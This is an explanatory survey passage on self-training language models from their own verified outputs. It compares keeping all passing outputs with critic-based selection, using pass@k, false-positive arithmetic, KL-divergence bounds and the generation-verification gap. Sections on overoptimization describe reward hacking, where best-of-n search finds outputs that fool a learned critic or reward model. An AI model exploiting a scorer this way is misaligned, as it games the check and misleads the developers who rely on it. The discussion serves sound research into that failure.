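# Learned critics versus keeping every verified output when a model trains on its own data

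## How a model trains on its own verified outputs

Self-training on verified outputs improves a language model without new human-written solutions. The model attempts a large set of tasks, an automatic check discards the attempts that fail, and fine-tuning (further training) on the rest makes similar outputs more likely. The method suits tasks where checking a solution takes far less effort than writing one, such as programming tasks with unit tests or math problems with known answers.

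Several attempts at the same task often pass verification, so the developer has to choose which ones go into the training set. The simplest policy is to keep them all. A more elaborate one is to train a second model, called a critic, to score the attempts, and to keep only the best. The choice can matter only if the passing attempts differ in whether they are actually correct or in how useful they are as training examples.

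### One round on one task

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, built a small version of the self-training loop in which a model writes short programs that transform strings. One task gives the model two examples, "Zoe Lee" becoming "L" and "Al Roy" becoming "R", and the model has to write a program that makes both changes.

1. **Sample.** The generator, which is the model under training, writes k candidate programs. Random sampling makes them differ. Strozzi used k = 8.
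2. **Verify.** The verifier, here an interpreter for the string language, runs every candidate on the two examples and rejects any that gives a wrong output. The candidates it accepts are the survivors.
3. **Select.** A selection rule decides which survivors enter the training set.
4. **Fine-tune.** After the first three steps on many tasks, the developer trains the generator on the selected outputs, each paired with its task.
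5. **Repeat.** The updated generator goes back to the first step.

A task with no survivors contributes nothing to the round.

In the example, a program that takes the first letter of the second word passes the verifier. So does a program that takes the third character from the end, because Lee and Roy both have three letters. Given "Ann Smith", the second program returns "i". It is a false positive, meaning that it passes the verifier but is wrong by a fuller standard. Strozzi's training rounds guarded against such programs by running each one on held-out examples before it could enter the training set, but many real tasks have no extra examples to hold out.

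### Counting what several attempts can reach

The usual measure of a generator that gets several tries is pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k sampled outputs solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n samples for a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The task's pass@k is then

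1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a random set of k samples contains no correct one.

If a generator writes ten programs for a task and three are right, its pass@1 is 0.30. Of the 45 possible pairs of programs, 21 contain only wrong ones, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 0.53. The same method gives a pass@5 of 0.92. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)² gives 0.51 for pass@2, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

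Pass@k assumes perfect selection. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score when an oracle who already knows the unit tests picks the best of k samples. A version of Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, solved 37.7% of 164 Python problems with one sample and 77.5% with the best of 100. When the researchers instead chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, the score was 44.5%. Most of the gap between the one-sample score and the oracle's score remained for a better selector to close.

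### The selection rules

Suppose the generator writes eight candidates, five pass verification, and a critic scores those five 0.92, 0.81, 0.77, 0.40 and 0.15. Four rules are in common use.

| Rule | What enters the training set | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-all rule | Every survivor | All five |
| Unranked pick | One survivor, taken without a critic | Any one of the five |
| Critic's top choice | The survivor with the highest score | The one at 0.92 |
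| Critic threshold | Every survivor that scores above a cut-off | Three, at a cut-off of 0.75 |

Some methods choose among verified outputs without a learned critic. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, picked a correct solution at random in some of their runs. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) keeps the first passing sample out of eight. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a weather-reporting agent, keeps at most two passing outputs per question, ranked by a hand-written rule that prefers fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses.

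The rules also weight tasks differently. Under the keep-all rule, an easy task with sixty verified outputs supplies sixty training examples, while a hard task with one supplies one. Keeping a single output per task weights these tasks equally. A threshold can make the weights unequal again by favoring tasks whose outputs the critic scores highly. Lambert's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* gives an example with five prompts and four scored completions for each. Selecting the top completion for each prompt yields one example per prompt. Selecting the five highest scores overall, which here gives the same set as a cut-off of 0.65, yields two completions of the third prompt and none of the fifth, whose best completion scored 0.6.

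Some terms vary in meaning between papers. "The naive baseline" means keeping every verified output in studies that train a model, but picking one output without ranking the candidates in studies of choosing a single answer. Strozzi uses both methods in one paper, where "naive-pick" selects one surviving candidate without a critic, while the training rounds keep every confirmed program. "Rejection sampling" also has two meanings. Lambert defines it as ranking by a learned reward model, whereas papers on mathematics often use it for keeping every output that passes the answer check.

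A critic that beats a random selection of the same size may still do worse than keeping every verified output, which gives the model more training data. Lambert's companion code pairs every critic-selected run with such a random selection, which is the right control for testing whether the critic's scores carry any information. Testing whether the critic's ranking helps more than the verified outputs it discards requires a separate comparison with keeping everything. Both comparisons need repeated runs because scores can vary with the random seed. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), keeping all eligible solutions scored 60.1% on the easier problems with one seed and 55.7% with another.

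### How a critic learns, and what it can add

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern for training critics. They assembled GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and fine-tuned a generator for two epochs (two passes through the training problems); longer training made its samples less varied. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second language model on those labels. Given a problem and a candidate solution, the second model outputs a probability that the solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues called it a verifier, and many papers still use that word for a critic, a model that gives a learned score instead of a fixed pass or fail. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the same kind of training data, sampled solutions with a binary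 label.

Such a critic can add information because the check used to label its training data can be fuller than the check available at selection time. In Strozzi's system, only the two visible examples are available at selection, and every surviving candidate fits both. The critic's training labels, though, also came from running candidates on held-out examples. The critic is prompted to judge whether a candidate captures the transformation "for unseen inputs of the same kind", and the system ranks candidates by the margin between its "yes" and its "no". After training on enough programs that count from the end of the string and then fail on longer surnames, a critic can give the next such program a low score, even though the program fits the visible examples.

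Ordinary test suites can also pass wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with an average of 3.1 tests each, with MBPP+, which has an average of 105.4 tests for each of the same tasks. Zhang trained a small model by reinforcement learning with the original tests as the reward, then audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger suite rejected. About 48% were verifiably wrong, so rejection by the larger suite did not by itself prove that a program had a bug. A wrong program that passes the weak tests will pass them every time the model generates it, so more sampling does not average the error away.

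An answer check misses a different kind of error, because it compares only the final answer and ignores the derivation. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three mathematics PhDs re-examine solutions that had matched the reference answer. The solutions came from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on problems it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The mathematicians judged 28% of the matching solutions faulty on problems where two attempts were enough to produce both a pass and a failure, 35% where it took three or four attempts, and 49% where it took five to eight.

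Simple probability accounts for the direction of that trend. If the generator is right with probability α, and a wrong output passes with probability ε, then the share of survivors that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

When the verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs (ε = 10%) and the generator is right half the time, 9% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the generator is right only 5% of the time, that share rises to 66%, because the same verifier has fewer correct outputs to accept.

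*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier noise, points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the developer also wants the reasoning to be valid.

In mathematics, a critic trained only on final-answer labels may still learn to judge the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained critics on such labels and compared their predictions with human judgments of each step. The predictions agreed more closely with the human judgments than with the training labels. This is surprising because final-answer labels mark some flawed reasoning as correct, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge of their own. One would expect a critic to learn the same errors. A plausible reason it does not is that sound steps follow patterns a model can learn, while the accidents that bring a bad derivation to the right number do not. Uesato and colleagues warn that the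 effect may be specific to their dataset, which was again GSM8K.

A critic's judgment may be shallow. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small critic did much better than a small generator with a large critic, and suspected that their critics often relied on coarse heuristics. Rao and colleagues gave two general-purpose language models the same task as their three mathematicians, and the models flagged far fewer solutions. In the hardest group, the models flagged 24% and 13%, while the mathematicians flagged 49%. Neither model had been trained as a critic on this generator's outputs, so the comparison is not quite fair to critics.

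### Where the loop came from

The current form of this loop comes from *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before each answer, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and used the improved model to generate new reasoning for the next round. Each round of training started from the original pre-trained model to limit overfitting. The basic procedure generated one output per question, so keeping every correct output was the same as keeping one per question. This filter relies on an assumption stated in the paper, that reasoning which leads to the right answer is better than reasoning which does not.

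Zelikman and colleagues also ran into the loop's main limitation. The model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so progress stops. They addressed this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and then training the model on that reasoning without the answer in the prompt.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named and simplified rejection sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions per GSM8K question and dropped those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation. The accuracy of LLaMA-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, rose from 35.9% to 41.7% on the test problems. Questions had an average of 53.3 correct solutions, but only 5.25 remained after the researchers removed those that repeated another solution's list of equations. They also tried keeping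 every correct solution, including repeats. Accuracy was about the same, though slightly lower for three of four models, and training took much longer. The 33-billion-parameter model produced an average of 88.7 correct solutions per question, but only 2.78 were distinct, and it gained nothing from the method.

Selecting outputs by a learned score is just as old. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained on a critic's top choice out of 96 samples, and in other runs on all correct solutions or one at random. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied a score threshold to machine translation, which has no pass-or-fail check, so the critic has to do all the filtering. ReST alternates between a Grow step, in which the generator writes many translations, and several Improve steps, in which it trains on those scoring above a cut-off that rises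 each time. On a German-to-English benchmark, training on all the generated translations gave an average score of 71.9, and four Improve steps on the same pool raised it to 77.8. These scores favor the method because they came from the same reward model that selected the translations, but human raters also preferred ReST's translations to those of the supervised baseline.

Some recent work still keeps every verified output. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), on language agents that operate in continuous time, samples four trajectories per training scenario. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's thoughts, tool calls and results on one task. The model trains on every trajectory that passes a set of automatic gates, and the process repeats with the updated model. The gates check both the result and the agent's conduct, including whether private reasoning leaked into its speech, a fault that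 alone disqualified 34% of fresh trajectories. The method uses neither a critic nor a stronger teacher model. *Marathoner* (2026) also keeps every trajectory that passed all its unit tests, 40,820 in total, but a larger model, Kimi K3, wrote them to train a smaller one. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, uses the same name, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, for a method that adds a critic. After the answer check, a language model rejected solutions with incoherent or poorly grounded reasoning, leaving about a million examples.

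## When ranking the survivors can change the result

Take correctness first, and leave aside for now whether one correct output teaches the generator more than another. If someone could check every survivor against a fuller standard than the verifier applied, each task would fall into one of four groups:

- No survivors. The verifier rejected every attempt, so there is nothing to rank.
- All right. Every survivor is correct, and any pick succeeds.
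- All wrong. Every survivor is a false positive, and any pick fails.
- Mixed. Some survivors are right and some are wrong, so the pick matters.

Let R be the share of tasks in the all-right group and M the share of mixed tasks. Suppose a selector picks one survivor per task, and on mixed tasks it picks a right one a fraction a of the time. Its success rate over all tasks is

R + M × a.

R and M do not depend on the selector. Replacing an unranked pick with a critic therefore gains

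M × (a_critic − a_unranked).

For an unranked pick, a is the average share of correct survivors on a mixed task. A perfect selector has a = 1 and reaches R + M, the verifier ceiling, which is the share of tasks with at least one truly correct survivor. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding limits for unfiltered outputs in *FUSE*, a method for combining several imperfect scorers. These are pass@1 for a random pick and pass@k for the best possible selector.

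Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, prove the same identity for pairs. They study an agent that drafts a response and revises it once, after which a scoring program chooses between the two versions. Let q be the probability that exactly one response in a pair is adequate. Let p be a selector's chance of picking the adequate one from such a pair, and let J = 2p − 1, so that guessing gives J = 0. Replacing selector h with selector h′ changes the expected share of adequate picks by

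(q / 2) × (J(h′) − J(h)).

The difference in J is twice the difference in accuracy, so this equals q × (p′ − p), the formula above with q in place of M. The formula holds because every selector gets the same result when both responses are adequate or neither is, so those pairs cancel out. If q is zero, no selector changes the result.

Xu and colleagues point out that the identity holds for a fixed set of pairs. In self-training, the set changes because fine-tuning changes what the generator writes, so a critic's gain in one round may not carry over to the next.

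### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. On 30 of them, no output survives. Each of the other 70 has four survivors. All four are correct on 40 tasks, all four are wrong on 10, and two are correct on the remaining 20. The critic picks a correct survivor on 90% of those 20 mixed tasks.

| Group | Tasks | Right with an unranked pick | Right with the critic | Wrong examples, keep-all rule | Wrong examples, critic's top choice |
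|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survivors | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All right | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Mixed | 20 | 10 | 18 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 58 | 80 of 280 | 12 of 70 |

The formula gives the same gain, 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.08, or eight tasks in a hundred. A perfect critic would add only two more, reaching the ceiling of 60.

In the keep-all set, 29% of the examples are wrong, compared with 17% in the critic's set. Picking one survivor per task without ranking them would give 20 wrong examples out of 70, which is also 29%. The whole improvement in this example therefore comes from the critic's scores, not from keeping only one survivor per task.

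The mixed group is smaller than the overall error rate would suggest. Of the 280 survivors, 71% are right. If each had an independent 71% chance of being right, about 51 of the 70 surviving tasks would be mixed, but only 20 are. The example assumes that errors cluster by task, as real errors seem to. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open-weight mathematics model, almost always solved about 40% of the problems in a large set and almost always missed about 18%. On some of the problems it often missed, it gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. These figures cover all attempts, before filtering. But when a weak verifier accepts a repeated mistake, a task's survivors will tend to be all wrong, and a critic's ranking can't help.

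The tasks in Strozzi's string-program tests fall into the same four groups. Averaged over six evaluation splits, about 41% of tasks had no survivors, 23% had only correct survivors, 13% had only incorrect ones and 24% had a mix. All of the critic's gain came from the mixed group.

### Ranking within a task, or a cut-off across tasks

In the example, ten of the critic's twelve wrong picks come from tasks where every surviving output is wrong. Better ranking cannot remove them, because the top-ranked survivor is kept even when all the survivors are wrong. A perfect ranker would still put ten wrong examples into a training set of 70.

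A score threshold can leave a task out altogether. Suppose the threshold keeps 90% of the right survivors (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of the wrong ones (its specificity). Of the 280 survivors, it keeps 180 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so only 4% of the training set is wrong. The set also has about three times as many right examples as the critic's top choices.

On these numbers the threshold looks better in every way, but it requires scores that are comparable across tasks. Ranking uses only their order within a task. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for best-of-N selection, which takes the highest-scored of N candidates and so depends only on the scores' ranks. A critic could therefore add 0.3 to every score on tasks about dates and still rank the candidates for each task equally well. With a threshold, the same critic would let in wrong programs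 for those tasks, and raising the threshold to exclude them would discard correct programs for other tasks. Testing the critic on pairs of candidates from the same task would never reveal the problem.

Even a well-calibrated critic will usually give survivors from hard tasks lower scores, since they are less likely to be right. A threshold then removes a larger share of the survivors from hard tasks than from easy ones. Tasks whose survivors are all wrong are the reason for using a threshold, but a critic may be least reliable on those tasks. Strozzi's generator and critic are two sets of adapter weights on one base model, so the critic could share the misunderstanding that made every survivor wrong.

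### Correct outputs that differ as training examples

An exact verifier accepts an output only if it is correct by the full standard. It leaves no all-wrong or mixed tasks, so M is zero and a critic cannot improve correctness. A proof checker comes close to this if the formal statement matches the theorem the developer had in mind, but an interpreter that checks only two examples does not.

Verified solutions can still differ in how useful they are for training. *Better, Faster* (2026) compares models trained on different selections of correct solutions, including selections by a score meant to detect overthinking. Training on solutions that did badly on that score produced a model that reasoned longer and was less accurate than one trained on randomly chosen correct solutions. Selecting shorter solutions made the model's reasoning more efficient but lowered its accuracy.

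A critic trained on right-or-wrong labels is not directly trained to judge usefulness. It can still rank survivors that are all correct, but the ranking may reflect little more than how typical each solution looks. Ranking by usefulness would require labels for usefulness, such as how much a model improves after training on an example, and those are far harder to collect than test results.

Usefulness also varies between tasks. *HS-STaR* (2025) sorts problems by estimated difficulty and finds that those at the boundary of the model's ability are the most useful for training. Training on the boundary group alone did 0.2 percentage points better than training on all the problems, while training on either of the other two groups alone did significantly worse. The experiment used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, so the result may not hold for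 fine-tuning on correct outputs only. If it does hold, a critic that ranks outputs within each task cannot favor the boundary problems, and a threshold on predicted correctness would shift the training set toward the easy ones.

### Easy tasks, volume and variety

The keep-all rule favors easy tasks because a task with pass rate p produces an average of k × p survivors from k attempts. Keeping only one survivor per task changes that average to 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one attempt passes.

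If the generator makes eight attempts at each task and every verified output is kept, a task it passes 90% of the time supplies 7.2 examples on average and one it passes 10% of the time supplies 0.8, a ratio of nine to one. If only one survivor per task is kept, the averages are 1.00 and 0.57, a ratio of less than two to one. This evens out the weighting of tasks equally whether a critic chooses the survivor or it is picked without ranking. If a critic-selected set beats a keep-all set, the more even weighting may be part of the reason.

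The invented example doesn't show this effect because every surviving task in it has four survivors. Suppose instead that all-right tasks have six survivors each, mixed tasks four and all-wrong tasks two, which is more realistic if the all-wrong tasks are hard. The keep-all set then has 60 wrong examples out of 340 (18%), while the critic's set still has 12 out of 70 (17%). The critic is as accurate as before and still beats an unranked pick by eight tasks, but its training set is hardly purer than the keep-all set, because the easy tasks add so many correct examples to the keep-all set. These percentages don't measure how much those extra easy examples help training.

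A developer can also rebalance the data without a critic, by sampling more where the generator fails. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule with two attempts at every problem, ten more at those with no correct answer, and a hundred more at those still unsolved. *AdaSTaR* (2025) confirms that ordinary self-training uses some problems too often and others too seldom, but reports that sampling harder problems to correct the imbalance raised false positives (right answers reached through wrong reasoning) by 9% on average. The earlier formula for the share of wrong survivors predicts such an increase. A critic might remove some of these added errors.

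Ranking also shrinks the training set. In the original example, the keep-all rule supplies 200 right examples and the critic's top choice supplies 58. This loss matters more when more of the 200 differ from one another. In Yuan and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, most of the solutions were repeats, but about five distinct ones remained per question, and a top-choice rule would have kept one of them.

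The loss is also systematic. A critic keeps whatever style it scores highly, on task after task, whereas an unranked pick discards three survivors out of four regardless of style. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the most important problem with the method is that repeated fine-tuning on top-scored outputs alone can collapse a model onto patterns that the scorer favors, even unnatural ones.

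The value of variety is hard to measure because methods that increase it often increase the number of correct outputs too. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) tested two methods for drawing out different solution strategies, and both produced more correct outputs than ordinary sampling on the same budget. As a control, the researchers also trained on only incorrect outputs, so that any gain could not come from having more correct examples.

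### Why more candidates can make a critic worse

The critic's accuracy on mixed tasks, treated as fixed so far, depends in practice on how many candidates it ranks, because choosing the highest score favors candidates whose scores are too high.

The effect is easiest to see in tasks where every survivor is wrong. Suppose a critic passes 10% of wrong survivors, independently of one another, and the developer keeps each task's top-scored survivor if it clears the cut-off. A task with one wrong survivor contributes a wrong example 10% of the time. With four, the chance is 34%, and with 50 it is over 99%. The critic's error rate per survivor is the same throughout, but more survivors mean more chances for a wrong one to pass, and the developer keeps the top-scored one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's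 curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

On mixed tasks, a larger pool also has an opposite effect, because it contains more correct survivors, some with very high scores. Cobbe and colleagues saw both effects on grade-school mathematics. With a six-billion-parameter critic, accuracy improved as they raised the number of solutions per problem to 400, then began to fall. They suspected that a large enough search finds solutions that fool the critic.

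Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall systematically. A reward model is a critic trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers let a large reward model stand in for the human judges and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then selected the best of n responses by a small model's score and graded the winner with the large one. The grade R followed the curve

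R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

The quantity d measures how far selection shifts the outputs from the generator's usual distribution, and α and β vary with the small model's size and training data. The grade peaks at d = α/(2β), then declines. Because d grows slowly, from 0.8 at n = 4 to 1.9 at n = 100 and 2.4 at n = 1,000, a developer can draw many samples before reaching the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

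Ordinary noise does not explain the decline. Suppose a score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. A candidate that scores one point above the mean then has an expected quality Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points above the mean. If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent advantage is luck. But a higher score still means a better candidate on average, so choosing from more candidates should never lower the expected quality. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have some other form.

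Gui and colleagues work out which forms of scoring error are dangerous. The extreme top of the score range matters most, because with 64 candidates the winner comes from the top 1% or so about half the time. When true quality has upper and lower limits and the errors are independent of it, normally distributed errors let the quality of the selected output keep improving as candidates are added. If the errors have somewhat fatter tails (a Laplace distribution), the improvement levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are rare but not negligible, quality eventually falls back to that of a random pick. It can fall even lower if the scores are noisiest for the worst outputs, because most of the extreme scores then belong to bad candidates.

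They also tested 13 published reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, they found no sign of trouble among the highest-scoring responses. The other six were all on MBPP+, a set of Python tasks with extended test suites, where the top eighth of scores contained a smaller share of correct programs than the whole pool. For three of those models, selecting by score did harm with two candidates or more. Correctness dropped by 7.6 percentage points with the largest of the three, Nemotron-340B, and by about 17 with the other two. These reward models ranked everything the generator wrote, including programs that a basic test suite would have rejected. A critic trained to rank survivors has a different task and may do better at it. Still, all the failures were in code, which is one of the main uses of self-training on verified outputs.

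More training data lets a critic withstand more selection, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the critic's training data and K, which corresponds to Gao's d², is the allowed shift away from the generator's distribution. Once K exceeds log M, further selection adds nothing to the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the limit by only about 41%. In experiments with critics of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

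The other remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. Cobbe and colleagues let the three to five top-ranked solutions out of 100 vote on the answer. Self-training offers more freedom, since a training set can hold several survivors of the same task. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, describe a rule that covers the whole range between keeping everything and keeping only the best. It accepts each candidate with probability

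exp((score − highest score) / β),

where the highest score is that of the best candidate not yet accepted. A very large β accepts everything, which is the keep-all rule when the candidates are survivors, and a β near zero leaves only the top choice. Take the five survivors from the earlier example, with scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.77, 0.40 and 0.15. At β = 0.5 their initial chances of acceptance are 100%, 80%, 74%, 35% and 21%. At β = 0.1 the second and third drop to 33% and 22%, and the last two fall below 1%. Liu and colleagues used the rule to build preference data for summarization and dialogue. They advise a small β only when the reward model is accurate and robust, and in practice they choose the value by validation.

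Softer selection has also helped in robot control, where *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that a moderate setting works better than picking the highest-scoring of 75 candidate actions. The benefit depends on how bad the critic is. In tests by Gui and colleagues, soft selection improved correctness over best-of-32 by about nine percentage points on the six failing combinations, but by less than one point on average across all 65. Capping the number of candidates did about as well.

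## Why selection is bounded by what the generator can produce

Selection can only choose from outputs the generator has already written. For a single task and a fixed verifier, a short calculation gives the exact effect of training on the selected outputs.

### Filtering as conditioning

Write q(y) for the probability that the generator produces output y on a task, and c for its pass rate, the total probability of all the outputs the verifier accepts. Under the keep-all rule, accepted outputs enter the training set in proportion to q(y). A model that fits this set perfectly gives y the probability

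π(y) = q(y) / c if the verifier accepts y, and 0 if it does not.

Keeping every verified output gives the generator's own distribution, conditioned on passing. At a pass rate of 25%, every accepted output becomes four times as likely, and every rejected output drops to zero probability. An accepted program that was ten times as common as another accepted program stays ten times as common. False positives also become four times as likely, so their share of the passing outputs does not change. An output that the generator could never produce still has zero probability. A second round on the same task changes nothing, because the pass rate is now 1.

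Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a new distribution π has moved from an old one q. It is the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. Here the ratio is 1/c for every such output, where c is the pass rate, so the divergence is −log c, or 1.39 at a pass rate of 25% and 4.61 at 1%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash* that every other distribution whose outputs all pass is further from the original by this measure.

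The same analysis also covers a gentler version of the step, which multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor without removing the wrong ones. This is the ideal solution to a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards passing and penalizes drift from the original model. The update cannot lower pass@k for any k. When a trained model loses solutions that its base model could find, the cause must be something the analysis leaves out, such as a small sample of correct outputs, or training on one task that changes the outputs on another.

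Removing repeated solutions, as Yuan and colleagues did on GSM8K, means that solutions no longer appear in the training data in proportion to how often the generator writes them. This gives rare solutions more weight relative to common ones, but it doesn't add any that the generator didn't write.

### What a ranking adds

Suppose a critic picks the highest-scored of n samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the resulting distribution has a divergence from the generator's of at most

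log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.20 for n = 8 and 3.17 for n = 64. Gao and colleagues, whose d is its square root, treated this expression as exact. It is nearly exact when the generator seldom writes the same output twice. With only two equally likely outputs, though, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the expression gives 5.9 at n = 1,000.

Best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, because the selected output has to be among the n samples. Best-of-8, for example, can raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most eight in a million.

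When the critic ranks survivors, its effect comes on top of the verifier's. If the pass rate is c and the critic takes the best of s survivors, the total divergence is at most

−log c + log s − (s − 1)/s.

With a pass rate of 25% and four survivors, the verifier contributes 1.39 and the critic at most 0.64.

Unlike filtering, ranking changes the generator further with each round. If the generator fits the selected outputs perfectly and the critic stays the same, two rounds of best-of-n have the same effect as one round of best-of-n². Three rounds of best-of-four therefore amount to best-of-64, and further rounds push the generator toward the single output the critic scores highest. A developer who picks a small n to avoid exploiting the critic's errors can still end up exploiting them after a few rounds.

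Ranking also narrows the range of outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when the selected distribution gives little probability to outputs that the original often produced. Its bound for best-of-n is n − 1 − log n, or 1.6 at n = 4 and 58.8 at n = 64. The keep-all rule doesn't change the relative frequencies of the outputs that pass verification, so the same divergence, measured among those outputs, is zero.

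### Rare successes and the sampling budget

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model can in principle produce any finite output, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability. Common sampling settings rule out some outputs by dropping the least likely tokens at each step. The chance of producing any of the others depends on the number of attempts. If a task has pass rate s, the probability that none of n independent attempts passes is (1 − s)^n.

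| Pass rate | No survivor in 8 tries | In 64 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 37% |

If a model solves each of a thousand tasks on 1% of attempts, eight attempts per task would produce training data for about 77 tasks, and 64 attempts per task for about 474.

A run of failures is weak evidence that the generator cannot solve a task. After n failures and no success, the 95% upper confidence limit on the pass rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Eight failures are compatible with a pass rate as high as 31%. In an example from Wu and colleagues, even 8,192 failures are compatible with a rate of 0.037%, or about one success in 2,700 attempts.

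A weak verifier makes hard tasks look more reachable than they are. Suppose the generator is right 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs. After eight attempts, 60% of tasks have an accepted output but only 8% have a correct one, so on a little over half of all tasks, every accepted output is wrong.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that best-of-N with a perfect selector succeeds if and only if the pre-trained model has a good coverage profile, which measures how well the model's probabilities cover the responses in a reference distribution. Coverage can get worse during training even as the KL divergence falls, so a lower pre-training loss does not guarantee a better starting point for self-training.

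### The gap between judging and producing

Even when a correct output is in the pool, something has to identify it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a judge contributes. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of generator f, and let f[w(g)] be its distribution after scores from judge g have reweighted its outputs. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f).

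If the judge discards outputs that score below a cut-off, the gap is the accuracy of the outputs it keeps minus the accuracy of all outputs. The relative gap divides each prompt's gain by its room for improvement, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as one half. If fine-tuning reproduces the filtered distribution's accuracy to within an error e, the trained model improves by at least the gap minus e.

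Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. In most of their experiments, each model judged its own answers without an answer key or training as a critic. They tried several kinds of judgment, including the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct" and a score out of ten that it gave after writing out its reasoning.

With the reasoned score, the relative gap on mathematics rose steadily with pre-training compute. Almost no method helped small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, although they solved some of the problems. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, up to 72 billion parameters. This makes sense, because a model that lacks a fact cannot use it to check an answer.

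Qwen-2 models of up to seven billion parameters got no benefit from judging their own solutions to 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, even though checking a completed grid is in principle much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9% of the puzzles, but filtering its solutions by its own judgment raised that figure by 17 percentage points. Whether verification is easier than generation therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

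Song and colleagues also repeated the loop with Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for small and large models alike. This roughly matches the conditioning argument, which predicts that the judge will have little left to remove once the generator has learned to avoid what it rejects. Part of the first round's improvement in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models came from learning the required answer format rather than from selection.

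### Sharpening and its coverage condition

It is not obvious why training should help a model that judges its own outputs and gets no outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation called sharpening. A model's most probable complete response may have a probability of only 1%, with the other 99% spread over thousands of other responses. If the most probable response also tends to be good, the model has useful knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Sharpening trains the model to give that response most of the time.

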